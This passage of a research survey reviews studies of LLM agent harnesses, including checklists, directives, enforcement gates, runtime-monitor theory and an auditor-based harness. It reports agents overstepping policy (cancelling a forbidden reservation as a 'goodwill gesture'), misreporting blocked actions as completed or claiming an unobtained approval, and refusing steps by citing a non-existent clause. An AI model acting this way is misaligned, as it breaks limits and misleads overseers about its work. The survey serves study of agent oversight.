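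The 4.3% figure comes from a run with the confidence threshold set to 1.0, where anything short of perfect confidence counts as low. The confidence test therefore ruled out almost no calls, and the cooldown and the preview did most of the filtering. At the default threshold of 0.72, which Jeong and Son tried only in the 18-game run, the agent called the model on 1.1% of turns and won as often as it did without the model. A low call rate shows that the gate was strict, but not that the model had little to offer on the other turns.

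The size of a residual also depends on the order in which parts are added. Jeong and Son added the model last, when there was little left to improve. Grand and colleagues started with the model, so in their experiment the residual is what the explicit layers added. GPT-5 playing alone had an F1 of 0.716, and programs that chose both its questions and its shots raised this only to 0.722. For Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker player, the full set of layers raised F1 from 0.367 to 0.764.

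### A good solver for a known game

An obvious objection is that Jeong and Son wrote a good Battleship program, so it is unsurprising that it did not need a language model. To address this, they ran several models as Captains on their own boards, without any of the four layers. Llama 4 Scout won no games. GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, won 29.6%. GPT-5-mini, a mid-size reasoning model, won 77.8%, or 42 games. The planning agent won 40, so the two effectively tied.

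Jeong and Son think this result makes the claim more precise. A model can play this game well, but explicit planning reaches the same level without calling one, which saves money. In the earlier study, 54 games cost about $144 with GPT-5 alone and $1.44 with Llama 4 Scout and the full set of layers, and the Llama setup also scored higher. But the result does not show that planning has to happen outside the model, since GPT-5-mini planned internally. Jeong and Son also used only the nine-billion-parameter model to write revisions, not GPT-5-mini, and they acknowledge that a larger model might change the result.

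The comparison also leaves out the work of writing the solver. A person had to know the rules, decide how to represent the possible boards and write the preview. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete playing programs for 16 one-player text games and revise them after feedback on illegal moves and rewards. The finished programs called no model and had an average reward of 0.870, against 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in only three. Counting model calls during play would miss Gemini's work in writing the whole strategy.

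Lou and colleagues could let a program fail thousands of times because a game can be restarted without consequence. A company cannot place thousands of trial orders for laptops to learn how its purchasing system behaves. Jeong and Son likewise warn that Battleship suits their method unusually well, since a computer can sample the possible boards and simulate any move exactly.

### Games with unknown rules

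*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) tests similar layers on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games in which the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. An agent's score depends on the levels it clears and on how few actions it uses compared with people. In the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a simulator of each game as it played. The harness blocked every real action until the simulator reproduced all the moves seen so far, and then searched the simulator for a route. The model scored 7.8 out of 100 playing directly, 61.1 in an ordinary coding harness and 93.3 with the checked simulator.

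In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a similar system and removed its parts one at a time. The complete system scored 72.9% with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Change to the system | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.9% |
| No check of the simulator against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the simulator | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a simulator | 58.8% |
| No halt when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

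In the Battleship experiment, a layer's measured effect depends on which layers were added before it. Removing one part from a complete system avoids this problem, although the effects of parts that depend on each other can still be hard to separate. Performance fell most when the agent was allowed to continue with a plan after one of its predictions had failed. In one level, the agent wrongly assumed it could use a refuelling station twice, and took 42 more actions after the first failed prediction before it ran out of energy.

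These gaps also depend on the model. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) lists a score of 100 on the 25 public games for GPT-6 Astra with an adapter that lets it run code. A strong enough model can apparently do what these harnesses were built to enforce, at least in games where it can write and run its own programs.

### Separating the layers in office work

Customer service is closer than Battleship to the work that companies give to agents, and its possible states are much harder to list. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used simulated retail tasks such as returns and changes to orders. Giving an agent a plan also gives it more text, so they compared real plans with sham plans of the same length, made of shuffled words from the shop's policy. Real plans raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). The gain was 13.0 points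 on more complex tasks and 2.1 on simpler ones. The plans were written by hand in advance, and Zhang and colleagues note that there is no record of what the writer knew about the solutions, so a plan made under ordinary conditions might help less.

In a separate set of runs, as in Battleship, adding layers did not consistently raise the success rate. Agents completed 37.9% of tasks with a minimal harness, 48.1% with a plan, and 35.9% with a plan plus repair, memory, tool management and a final check. The full harness had far fewer runs than the others, so its exact rank is uncertain.

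How useful the final check appears depends on the measure. It runs after the agent has finished, so it cannot raise the success rate, but it can stop the system from accepting wrong results. Used without the other additions, it rejected 61% of wrong results and 17% of correct ones. With it, the system accepted a wrong result in 21.0% of runs, compared with 58.3% for the minimal harness. The check cost less than one cent per task. However, rejecting a result does not reverse a refund that the agent has already paid.

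## Showing, instructing or enforcing task state: a controlled comparison

A harness that keeps a record of the task can show the record to the model, tell the model what the record implies for the current request, or block actions that conflict with it. Developers usually build one of these into a product and evaluate the product as a whole, so their results don't show how much the choice matters. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares all three with each other and with an ordinary transcript, using the same models and tasks.

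### The task and its rules

Each test episode is an invented procurement project with 5 to 18 steps, such as requesting quotes or placing the main order. A brief lists the steps and their prerequisites. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order, cancels one halfway through, changes some prerequisites and brings up finished steps again.

Zhang and colleagues describe the state of a project as

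*G* = ⟨*V*, *E*, σ, α⟩.

*V* is the set of steps, and *E* is the set of prerequisite pairs, where (*u*, *v*) means that *v* requires *u*. The function σ gives each step one of four statuses. A step is cancelled if the user has cancelled it, done if there is valid evidence that it ran, blocked if any of its prerequisites is not done, and otherwise to do. The set α contains the finished steps that the user, in the current request, has explicitly told the agent to repeat.

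These definitions determine the correct response to every request. The agent should run a step exactly once if it is still to be done or if the user has ordered a repeat. It should confirm that a finished step is done without repeating it, say what a blocked step is missing, and decline to run a cancelled step. An agent can get this wrong in six ways.

| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without authorisation |
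| Superseded execution | Runs a cancelled step |
| Premature execution | Runs a blocked step |
| Omission | Fails to run an eligible step that the user asked for |
| Unrequested execution | Runs a different step from the one requested |
| Refused redo | Declines to repeat a step after an explicit order |

An episode succeeds only if the agent makes none of these errors. With ten steps and only the transcript to rely on, Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, responded correctly on 91% of the scored turns but succeeded in 38% of episodes.

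### Receipts

The agent carries out a step by writing a receipt, and only a receipt can mark the step as done. A receipt is a line containing the step's completion code and the request's work-order number, such as "ref RC-4808/#W1941". The brief gives the code for each step. Each user request carries a new work-order number, so a receipt copied from an earlier request doesn't count.

In this version of the test, the step consists only of writing the line, so the evidence still comes from the model's own output. Zhang and colleagues also built a version with working tools, where each tool writes the work-order number into a file. That is closer to a record a company could rely on, though it still shows only that a step ran, not that the work was good.

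### The four conditions

The agent works under one of four conditions:

- With the raw transcript, it has the brief and the conversation so far.
- With the checklist, the harness also adds the status of every step to each user message. The test program supplies these statuses, so they are always accurate.
- With directives, the harness adds one instruction about the requested step, for example that it is already done and the agent should not redo it.
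- With the enforcement gate, the harness adds the same directive and also rejects any attempt to run a step that is cancelled, blocked, or done without authorisation to repeat it.

To produce directives, the harness first has the model convert the brief into a graph of steps and prerequisites. On each turn, a separate call to the same model, the matcher, identifies which step the request refers to and whether it asks to repeat that step. Ordinary code then looks up the status and picks the directive. Mistakes in the graph or the matching can therefore lead to wrong directives and wrong decisions by the gate. The checklist has no such mistakes, which gives it an advantage in the comparison.

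### When a finished step comes up again

In one ten-step episode, Qwen3-235B obtained a delivery insurance certificate on turn 15 and received credit for it. On turn 20, the user asked the model to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but did not ask it to redo the step. According to the brief, each step is performed once, so the model should have confirmed that it already had the certificate.

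| Condition | Agent's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Wrote a new booking line | Step repeated |
| Checklist | Noted that the checklist marked the step as done, then wrote a new booking line | Step repeated |
| Directive | Cited the old work order and said that no action was needed | Correct |
| Enforcement gate | Cited the old receipt | Correct; the gate had nothing to block |

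To find out why accurate information was not enough, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such turns from the raw-transcript runs, changing one thing in each.

| Change | Share of replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt (the standing instructions) | 21% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
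| Directive added to the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's earlier booking line rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply deleted | 79% |

When the model repeated a step, it had usually checked that the prerequisites were complete without checking whether the step itself was already done. It avoided the mistake mainly by finding its own earlier booking line. This suggests caution about compaction, since a summary may turn such a line into prose, but the experiment did not test compaction.

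The smaller Qwen3.6-35B failed in a different way. In more than half of its repeats, it stated that the step was done and then wrote a new booking line anyway. It repeated the step on 47% of these turns in the text version but only 2% with working tools, so the text version greatly overstates the problem for this model.

### How often each condition succeeded

The main results for ten-step projects come from 128 episodes per condition.

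| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Enforcement gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B did significantly better at each stronger level of control. With reasoning on every turn, none of the differences between neighbouring conditions was significant. Reasoning more than doubled the success rate with the raw transcript, which left much less room for the harness to improve it. On larger projects, with 15 steps and more prerequisites, the checklist still raised the reasoning model's success rate from 63% to 88%, but the gate (93%) did no better than directives (95%).

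The gate's high scores come largely from its design. Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with a trivial program that tries to run every step the user mentions and remembers nothing. This program succeeded in 99% of episodes with the gate in place. The 98% in the table therefore shows that the harness kept a nearly correct record, and hardly measures the model. The comparison between showing and instructing is more informative, because the model can ignore what it reads in both cases.

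The size of that difference depends on a scoring rule. The agent sometimes declined a request but mentioned the code and the new work-order number, which the main scoring counts as running the step. If such replies count as refusals, the raw transcript rises to 50%, the checklist to 79% and directives to 90%, while the gate stays at 98%. With ten steps, directives then no longer differ significantly from either the checklist or the gate.

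The version with working tools avoids this ambiguity, since a tool either runs or doesn't. With 50 episodes per condition, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% of episodes with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with the gate. The large gain from directives therefore seems real. The gate blocked no calls in these runs, so enforcement itself added nothing.

Stating the rule in the brief is a much simpler change than any of these. Using the transcript alone, Qwen3-235B with reasoning succeeded in 29% of episodes when the brief did not say that each step is performed only once, and in 80% after the researchers added that sentence. They had also changed the timing of the trap questions, which may account for part of the gain, so they tested the sentence separately on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study. With reasoning, the new timing and no checklist, directives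 or gate, it succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without the sentence and in all 32 with it. A strong model with clear instructions may not need a separate record of task state, at least in projects of this length.

In ten-step projects with the earlier brief, the directives and the gate each used about 8% fewer tokens than the raw transcript, because the model wrote shorter replies and then had less text to reread. Counting the extra calls for the graph and the matcher would bring both to about the same total as the transcript. The checklist used 34% more tokens than the transcript because each copy of it stayed in the conversation.

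### A ledger the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own status ledger, with no outside check on the entries. The harness showed the model this ledger on each turn, in the same place as the checklist. The agent succeeded in 70% of the ten-step episodes, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist, and in 79% of the larger ones, compared with 59%.

They suggest that writing down a status influences a model more than reading one does. This would fit the replayed turns, where the model relied on its own earlier lines. But the advantage nearly disappears under the alternative scoring, where the ledger scores 81% and 80% and the checklist 79% and 77%, so much of the gain may come from how the agent phrases a refusal. The ledger also had the familiar weakness of a plan file that only the model reads. In 44 of the 46 cases where the agent repeated a finished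 step on the turn when the user mentioned it, the ledger already listed that step as done.

Retrieval memory did far worse as the main record. Such a system stores past exchanges and fetches those that seem relevant to the current message. The agent saw the brief, the last two exchanges and the retrieved text, but not the rest of the transcript. Fetching the five most similar exchanges produced no successes in 128 ten-step episodes and two in 128 larger ones. Mem0, a memory product that extracts facts from conversations, produced no successes at either size. Most of the errors were omissions. A search for text resembling "place the main order" can miss receipts for that order's prerequisites.

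Using simple retrieval to add similar exchanges to the full transcript raised success from 38% to 67%. Mem0 reached 43%, which is not significantly better than the transcript alone. Simple retrieval returned the agent's old booking lines word for word, while Mem0 restated them in prose.

### Where each condition breaks down

Directives work only if the agent follows them. On the larger projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85.4% of the directives not to run a step, Qwen3-235B followed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. The lapses clustered in certain episodes, as other errors on long tasks do. An episode contained about 5.5 such directives, so if lapses were independent, about 74% of Qwen3-235B's episodes and 41% of Qwen3.6-35B's would have had none. The actual figures were 83% and 71%.

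A gate can stop a disobedient agent, but it can't correct errors in the task state it relies on. To measure the effect of such errors, Zhang and colleagues introduced them at random during the larger projects. Some marked an unfinished step as done, some erased a completed step, and others deleted a prerequisite.

| Average number of errors introduced per episode | Success with the gate |
|---|---|
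| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

Some errors did much more damage than others. Among episodes with exactly one error, falsely marking a step as done caused failure in all 12 cases, erasing a completed step in 7 of 14, and deleting a prerequisite in none. When the record wrongly listed a step as done, the agent followed the harness's instruction to skip it, and nothing in the conversation looked like a fault. An outdated plan in shared memory can mislead an agent in the same way.

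Most of this damage can be repaired using receipts. The log of accepted receipts was separate from the corrupted state, and Zhang and colleagues used it afterwards to recompute which steps were done. This restored the right decision at 409 of the 417 points where the three levels of corruption had changed it. They did not rerun the episodes with the repair in place, so its effect on success is unknown. A receipt also can't restore a deleted prerequisite, because it records which steps ran, not which steps had to come before them.

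The matcher is another weak point. In the main test, the user's wording stayed close to the brief, and the matcher identified the right step almost every time. Zhang and colleagues then had another model reword all the requests in 64 of the larger episodes.

| Condition | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% |
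| Enforcement gate | 100% | 78% |

The matcher still chose the right step on about 98% of turns. Nearly all its mistakes involved one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it assigned to a neighbouring step instead of the main equipment order. The harness then reported the order as already done or blocked, and the agent skipped it. The same model interpreted the phrase correctly when it read the transcript without the harness, so the harness had introduced the error.

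Some requests could also refer to either of two eligible steps, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. In 32 of 111 such cases, it ran one of them instead. The gate allowed this because both steps were permitted, and a gate of this kind can't check which one the user wanted.

Blocking an action can also leave a misleading transcript. In the original design, the agent learned of a rejection only on the next turn. The gate blocked 86 attempts by Qwen3.6-35B, and the agent's replies presented 70 of them as completed. When the harness reported the rejection immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of 89 cases had this error, and the success rate did not change.

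### Why a gate can refuse an action but not force one

Computer security researchers studied the limits of such gates long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops it just before it breaks a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" never happens. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Formally, if a sequence of actions σ breaks the rule, then so does every continuation of it:

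¬*P*(σ) ⇒ ¬*P*(σ; τ) for every τ.

"Never place an order before approval" is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a breach. "Place every order that the user requests" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not yet placed an order may still do so, which means there is no point at which a monitor could detect a violation and step in.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extended the theory to monitors with more powers. A truncation monitor can only halt the program. A suppression monitor can drop individual actions and let the program continue, an insertion monitor can add actions, and an edit monitor can do both. The paper illustrates the difference with a cable car whose passengers must show a ticket, either before or after boarding. If someone boards without having shown one, a suppression monitor may be wrong whether it allows or blocks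 the boarding, because it can't tell whether the passenger will show a ticket later. An insertion monitor can solve the problem by adding the missing action.

Zhang and colleagues' gate is a suppression monitor, so it can't make the agent carry out a step it has left undone. Letting the harness insert actions would help in some cases. If all the details of an order are settled, ordinary code can place it. But *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) points out that a monitor that can block an action may be unable to insert it, for example because it lacks a secret key. In the laptop purchase, the harness can block the order but can't supply the finance department's approval.

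When the researchers moved the directives from the user's message to the system prompt, Qwen3.6-35B gave them less weight, and its success rate with the gate fell from 97% to 26% on the larger projects. The gate still blocked forbidden steps, but the agent left too many of the required ones undone. Zhang and colleagues write that enforcement does not depend on the agent's obedience. That is true of blocking forbidden steps, but finishing the project does depend on it.

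Ligatti and colleagues also require a good monitor to be sound and transparent. A sound monitor lets through only behaviour that obeys the rule, and a transparent one does not change the effect of behaviour that was already correct. Soundness alone is not enough, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound but useless. Across ten sets of runs with Qwen3-235B, the gate condition had 68 omissions. In 35 of them, the harness wrongly classed an eligible step as blocked, which is a failure of transparency. In 17, the agent declined a step that the harness had instructed it to run, and nine of those refusals cited a project-termination clause that did not exist. In the other 16, the agent gave a wrong code or work-order number.

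A simple program could have detected the errors that the harness caused. It checks for missing completion codes, cancelled steps still listed as prerequisites, and circular dependencies, and it doesn't need the correct answers. It flagged every episode in which the harness wrongly blocked a step.

### A gate in airline customer service

All these projects came from one generator, with a cooperative user and tools that never failed. A second set of projects, about releasing software, gave similar results for directives and the gate, but the checklist did not help. Zhang and colleagues also used τ²-bench, a benchmark they had not designed, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Its airline section suits a gate well because the booking system will cancel any reservation on request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids the agent to cancel.

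A model converted the policy into 16 rules, and the harness checked each proposed change to the database against them. The researchers also tried two weaker uses of the same rules. One displayed the relevant facts and restrictions whenever the agent looked up a record. The other rejected a forbidden change once with an explanation, but let it through if the agent tried again. Qwen3-235B, without reasoning, made 100 attempts under each condition.

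| Use of the rules | Tasks solved | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the written policy | 39% | 26 |
| Shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 0 |

The gate's gain of 15 percentage points has a 95% interval from 4 to 26. The agent solved about as many tasks with the gate as when it was shown the rules, but only the gate prevented every forbidden change. In one conversation, the agent acknowledged the warning and then cancelled an ineligible reservation as a "goodwill gesture", because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

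The same gate made no significant difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which solved 73.0% of tasks without it and 75.5% with it. That model proposed a forbidden change in only 3.5% of attempts, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B, so blocking those changes could have raised its success rate by at most 3.5 points. Most of its harmful changes used an allowed operation with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight, which the rules could not detect.

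The quality of the rules also varied between conversions. The version in the experiment blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the benchmark's reference solutions, but the researchers had adjusted two kinds of rule after comparing them with those solutions. A new conversion of the same policy without these adjustments would have blocked 10 of the 49, mostly because the model read one part of the policy too strictly. A company without reference solutions might discover such a mistake only when the gate turned away legitimate customers.

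In *Reason Less, Verify More*, an independent study, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used simple handwritten rules on the same airline tasks. Four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. Consistency improved even more, with pass^5 rising from 8% to 26%. For the much stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and they did not repeat the experiment.

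Their results also show where the gain came from. For GPT-4o-mini, a gate blocked something in 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those rose by 19.2 points. On the other 24, it rose by 5.0 points, which could be chance. The overall gain is the weighted sum

0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 = 12.4 points.

A gate's share of any gain is therefore limited by how often it acts and how often the agent then finds a correct way to continue. Agents do sometimes recover, which the formal planning tests had left open, but in one task GPT-4o-mini kept running into the gate and failed all five attempts.

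Reddy and colleagues also checked each gate separately, including a fifth that they left out of the final set. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 cases where it blocked an action, and it accounted for nearly all the improvement. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42 cases, so it mostly blocked correct actions, which the overall result did not show. When all five gates were active, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, while removing any one of the others raised it slightly.

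The gate did not help in the retail section of τ²-bench, where the success rate went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shop's tools already reject forbidden changes and return an error, so an extra gate mostly repeats their checks. The gate also had a bug that blocked some corrected attempts. A company that controls its own tools can put the rule in them instead of in a gate, which protects the database from every agent and program that uses it.

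### Tasks that depend on noticing something

A gate did the most harm on *PM-Bench*, a test of whether agents remember to act at the right moment. Liu and Gabriel (2026) based it on Virtual Week, a psychological test. An agent goes through seven simulated days while keeping track of 81 intentions, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The cue to act may appear in the story, on a clock or in a source such as email, but the agent sees the clock and these sources only if it checks them. The score is F1, as in Battleship, so both false alarms and missed actions lower it.

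More prompting did not reliably help. Liu and Gabriel found that automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes increased false alarms across eight models from 199 to 489, and average F1 fell slightly, from 0.60 to 0.58.

Zhang and colleagues adapted their four conditions to this test and added two more. The harness had the model build the record of intentions from the text, so the checklist was no longer guaranteed to be accurate. The matcher now had to judge from the story whether it was time to act. One gate blocked every action that the matcher did not consider due, while the other blocked only actions recorded as done or cancelled.

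| Condition | F1, Qwen3-235B | F1, Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

These are averages of four runs through the same simulated week, so they give no indication of how much results would vary between weeks.

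The checklist was the best method for Qwen3-235B and tied with directives for Qwen3.6-35B. It reminded the agent what each intention was waiting for, and Qwen3-235B's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. With directives, that model completed 70% of intentions, compared with 64% with the checklist, but its false alarms rose to 16 per run because it also acted on the matcher's mistakes.

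With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognised only 37% of the actions that were due. The gate that relied on the matcher blocked about 22 actions per run, of which 17 were correct, and the agent did worse than with no help. Changing the gate to use recorded status removed most of the harm. It also left the gate with little to block, because the benchmark already hides completed intentions from the agent's menu.

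No condition solved the problem of agents failing to check the sources where cues appear. Fifteen of the intentions had cues that appeared only in sources such as email, and Qwen3-235B missed all 15 even when it was shown the checklist.

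## A manager, an executor and an auditor: LongHorizon-Harness

In the procurement test, a step counted as done once the agent had written the right codes in a line of text. Most computer work can't be checked that way. If an agent has to restyle the headings in a report, someone or something has to open the report to see whether it did. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a separate agent, as does Anthropic's application builder, which a later section covers. The harness, which a team at Alibaba released in August 2026, runs an existing agent such as Claude Code in short sessions and has an auditor inspect the computer after each one.

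LongHorizon-Harness is designed to fix two weaknesses of ordinary harnesses: the agent tracks the task in the same growing context in which it works, and it judges for itself whether a step is finished.

### One round

Work proceeds in rounds, with up to 25 in the experiments. Ma and colleagues write round *i* as three functions, one for each role:

- executor: (*e*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) = Φ_exec(*T*, *S*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ; *e*ᵢ₋₁)
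- auditor: *v*ᵢ = Φ_aud(*T*, *S*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ; *e*ᵢ)
- manager: (*S*ᵢ₊₁, *q*ᵢ₊₁, *c*ᵢ₊₁) = Φ_mgr(*T*, *S*ᵢ, *V*ᵢ)

*T* is the original task, *S* the task state, *c* the subtask contract and *e* the state of the computer. *o* is the executor's report, *v* is the audit report, and *V* is the collection of audit reports so far. *q* is the manager's decision about what happens next. The manager's function does not include *e*, because the manager can neither observe nor operate the computer.

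| Role | What it receives | What it may do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The task, the task state and every audit report | Nothing on the computer, not even open a file or take a screenshot | A new task state, a decision and, if work remains, a contract |
| Executor | The task, the task state, the contract and the audit reports it cites | Change the computer, through either the screen or the command line | A report on what it did |
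| Auditor | The same, plus the executor's report | Inspect the computer without changing it | An audit report |

The executor starts each round with a fresh context and has 30 minutes to work. The harness then discards the executor's transcript, and not even the auditor sees it.

The task state contains three types of record. A requirement is something the task demands, an artifact is a file or other output, and a fact is information about the environment that later rounds need. Each record is marked completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, with a reference to the audit evidence for that status. Every requirement starts as pending, and the executor's own report cannot change that, because a record needs a clean audit to be marked completed.

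Suppose the harness is handling the purchase of 40 laptops and has reached the approval step. The manager writes a contract with a goal (get finance's decision on €48,000), acceptance criteria (the finance system shows an approval for that amount) and a constraint (do not place the order). The manager also cites the audit report that confirmed the supplier and price. The executor submits the request, sees "request received" and reports that it has obtained approval. The auditor opens the finance system and finds a request number but no decision.

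Its audit report marks the contract as complete, incomplete or blocked. It separately rates the integrity of the work as clean, suspect or a violation, based on factors such as whether files are genuine and whether anything changed that should not have. Here the result is incomplete but clean, so the approval stays pending.

The manager then makes one of four decisions. EXECUTE starts another round with a new contract. DONE ends the run when the audited state satisfies the whole task. BLOCKED ends it when no permitted action would help. ASK requests information or authorisation from the user. The manager should choose ASK if, for example, finance needs a cost centre that only the operator knows.

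Ordinary code made the final decision in the procurement gate by looking up a status, whereas in this harness models write the contracts, judge the evidence and update the record. All three roles used the same model in the main experiments, so they may miss the same errors. But unlike the critic in the formal planning tests, this auditor can look at the environment.

The harness enforces the read-only rule partly by monitoring the files that matter to the task. If one changes during an audit, that audit can't support a completed record. But monitoring files would not reveal a careless click in a remote finance system, so a company would do better to give the auditor a read-only account. The software page for *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists stronger read-only checks among the changes of 6 August. The software also lets users assign a different model to each role,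 which could make the auditor more independent.

### Results with the same model

Ma and colleagues mainly tested Qwen 3.7-Plus, one of Alibaba's own models.

| Benchmark | Model | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench: 114 tasks that need both desktop programs and the command line | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line tasks, three runs each | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
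| OSWorld 2.0: 108 office and desktop tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0: 34 of these tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3% for the last row, which would fit 35 tasks rather than 34.

The best evidence comes from WeaveBench. The harness, with Claude Code as its executor, passed 92 tasks, while Claude Code alone passed 59 with the same model. That difference is far too large to be chance. The improvement looks smaller in the scores, though. A judge model grades each task from 0 to 1, with 0.8 as a pass, and the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.835. Among the 17 games tasks, passes rose from five to ten, but four of the five new passes had scored between 0.72 and 0.75 without the harness.

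The Terminal-Bench comparison also used Claude Code for both the harness and the baseline. The harness succeeded in 206 of 267 runs, compared with 186 for the baseline. If the runs were independent, that difference would be about two standard errors, which is borderline statistically significant.

The OSWorld comparisons are weaker evidence. The baseline was the benchmark's official run, in which the model could use only the screen and took one action at a time, although the software page labels it "Claude Code". LongHorizon-Harness could also use the command line, which is often a much easier way to edit or search files. The numbers are also small. Qwen completed nine tasks with the harness and three without it, while Opus completed 12 with it and seven without. Opus completed eight tasks only with the harness and three only without it. If the harness made no difference, a split at least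 that uneven would still occur more than one time in five.

On Terminal-Bench, the improvement came mainly from tasks that leave lasting, checkable results. Successful runs rose from 16 to 24 of 27 in system administration and from 55 to 65 of 78 in software engineering. Some analytical categories got worse. Successful runs fell from 11 to 9 of 12 in mathematics and from 19 to 16 of 24 in data science, and the only video-processing task went from one success in three runs to none.

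Drops of two or three runs may be chance, but Ma and colleagues offer two plausible reasons for them. An auditor can reject a wrong proof but can't make the model able to find a correct one, and a short task has little progress to track. Some of these tasks also have hidden thresholds or scoring rules. If the manager misreads what the task requires, it writes the mistake into the contract, and the auditor may then confirm a wrong answer.

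### What the auditor catches

Ma and colleagues compare several pairs of runs, each pair on the same task. In one pair, the agent had to find when a video stream had degraded and support the answer with browser charts and a recording of network traffic. A dialog in Wireshark, a program for reading such recordings, stopped responding. Without the harness, Qwen detected this but kept returning to the dialog for more than 400 steps. It never collected the remaining evidence and scored 0.59. With the harness, the task state recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence. Later executors turned to collecting that evidence, and the run scored 0.92.

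Either the record or the fresh contexts could explain this. An executor that starts with a short note about a broken dialog does not have hundreds of earlier attempts in its context that might lead it to try again.

Another task required using LibreOffice, an office program, to give the headings in a document the correct style. Without the harness, Qwen edited the file's XML directly and stopped when the headings looked right. It scored zero for skipping the required procedure. With the harness, the executor used LibreOffice, the auditor read the XML to confirm that all 15 headings had the right style, and the run scored 0.89.

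Ma and colleagues present this as a success for auditing, but the audit did not change the outcome because the executor had already followed the procedure when the auditor looked. The auditor also had no transcript, and correct styles in a file do not show how the executor applied them. A contract that spells out the procedure is a more likely cause of the success.

The audit clearly mattered in a task about Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs. The executor saved a screenshot of one view under the name of another. A check that the file existed would have passed, but the auditor looked at the picture and rejected it. The manager then issued a contract to capture the right view.

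Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give a better idea than these chosen examples of how often an auditor would have something to find. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run, which favours auditing after every round over a single check at the end.

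In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but nothing done in response removed the error. So an audit has to affect what happens next, as it does when a rejected result stays pending. The study included only failures, so it can't show how often an auditor would reject good work.

### What the checking costs

The last two columns of this table follow from the token totals and shares that Ma and colleagues report.

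| Benchmark | Total tokens, relative to the baseline | Auditor's share of the total | Auditor alone, relative to the baseline | Executors alone, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 2.3 times | 19.4% | 0.45 times | 1.8 times |
| OSWorld 2.0 (output tokens only) | 3.6 times | 24.8% | 0.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.76 times | 38.1% | 0.3 times | 0.4 times |

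The manager, which keeps the record, used only 2% to 8% of the tokens. Independent checking used many more. On WeaveBench and OSWorld, the harness used more tokens than the plain agent, mostly because its executors did more work. On Terminal-Bench, the executors used so few tokens that the harness used 24% fewer than the plain agent overall, even though more than a third of its tokens went to audits.

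Token use also depends on the model. On the 17 games tasks, the harness raised Qwen's average from 10.7 million tokens per task to 34.3 million but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 16.5 million to 11.1 million. Both models scored higher with the harness. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model satisfies more contracts on the first attempt, while a weaker one goes through more rounds of failed audits and new plans.

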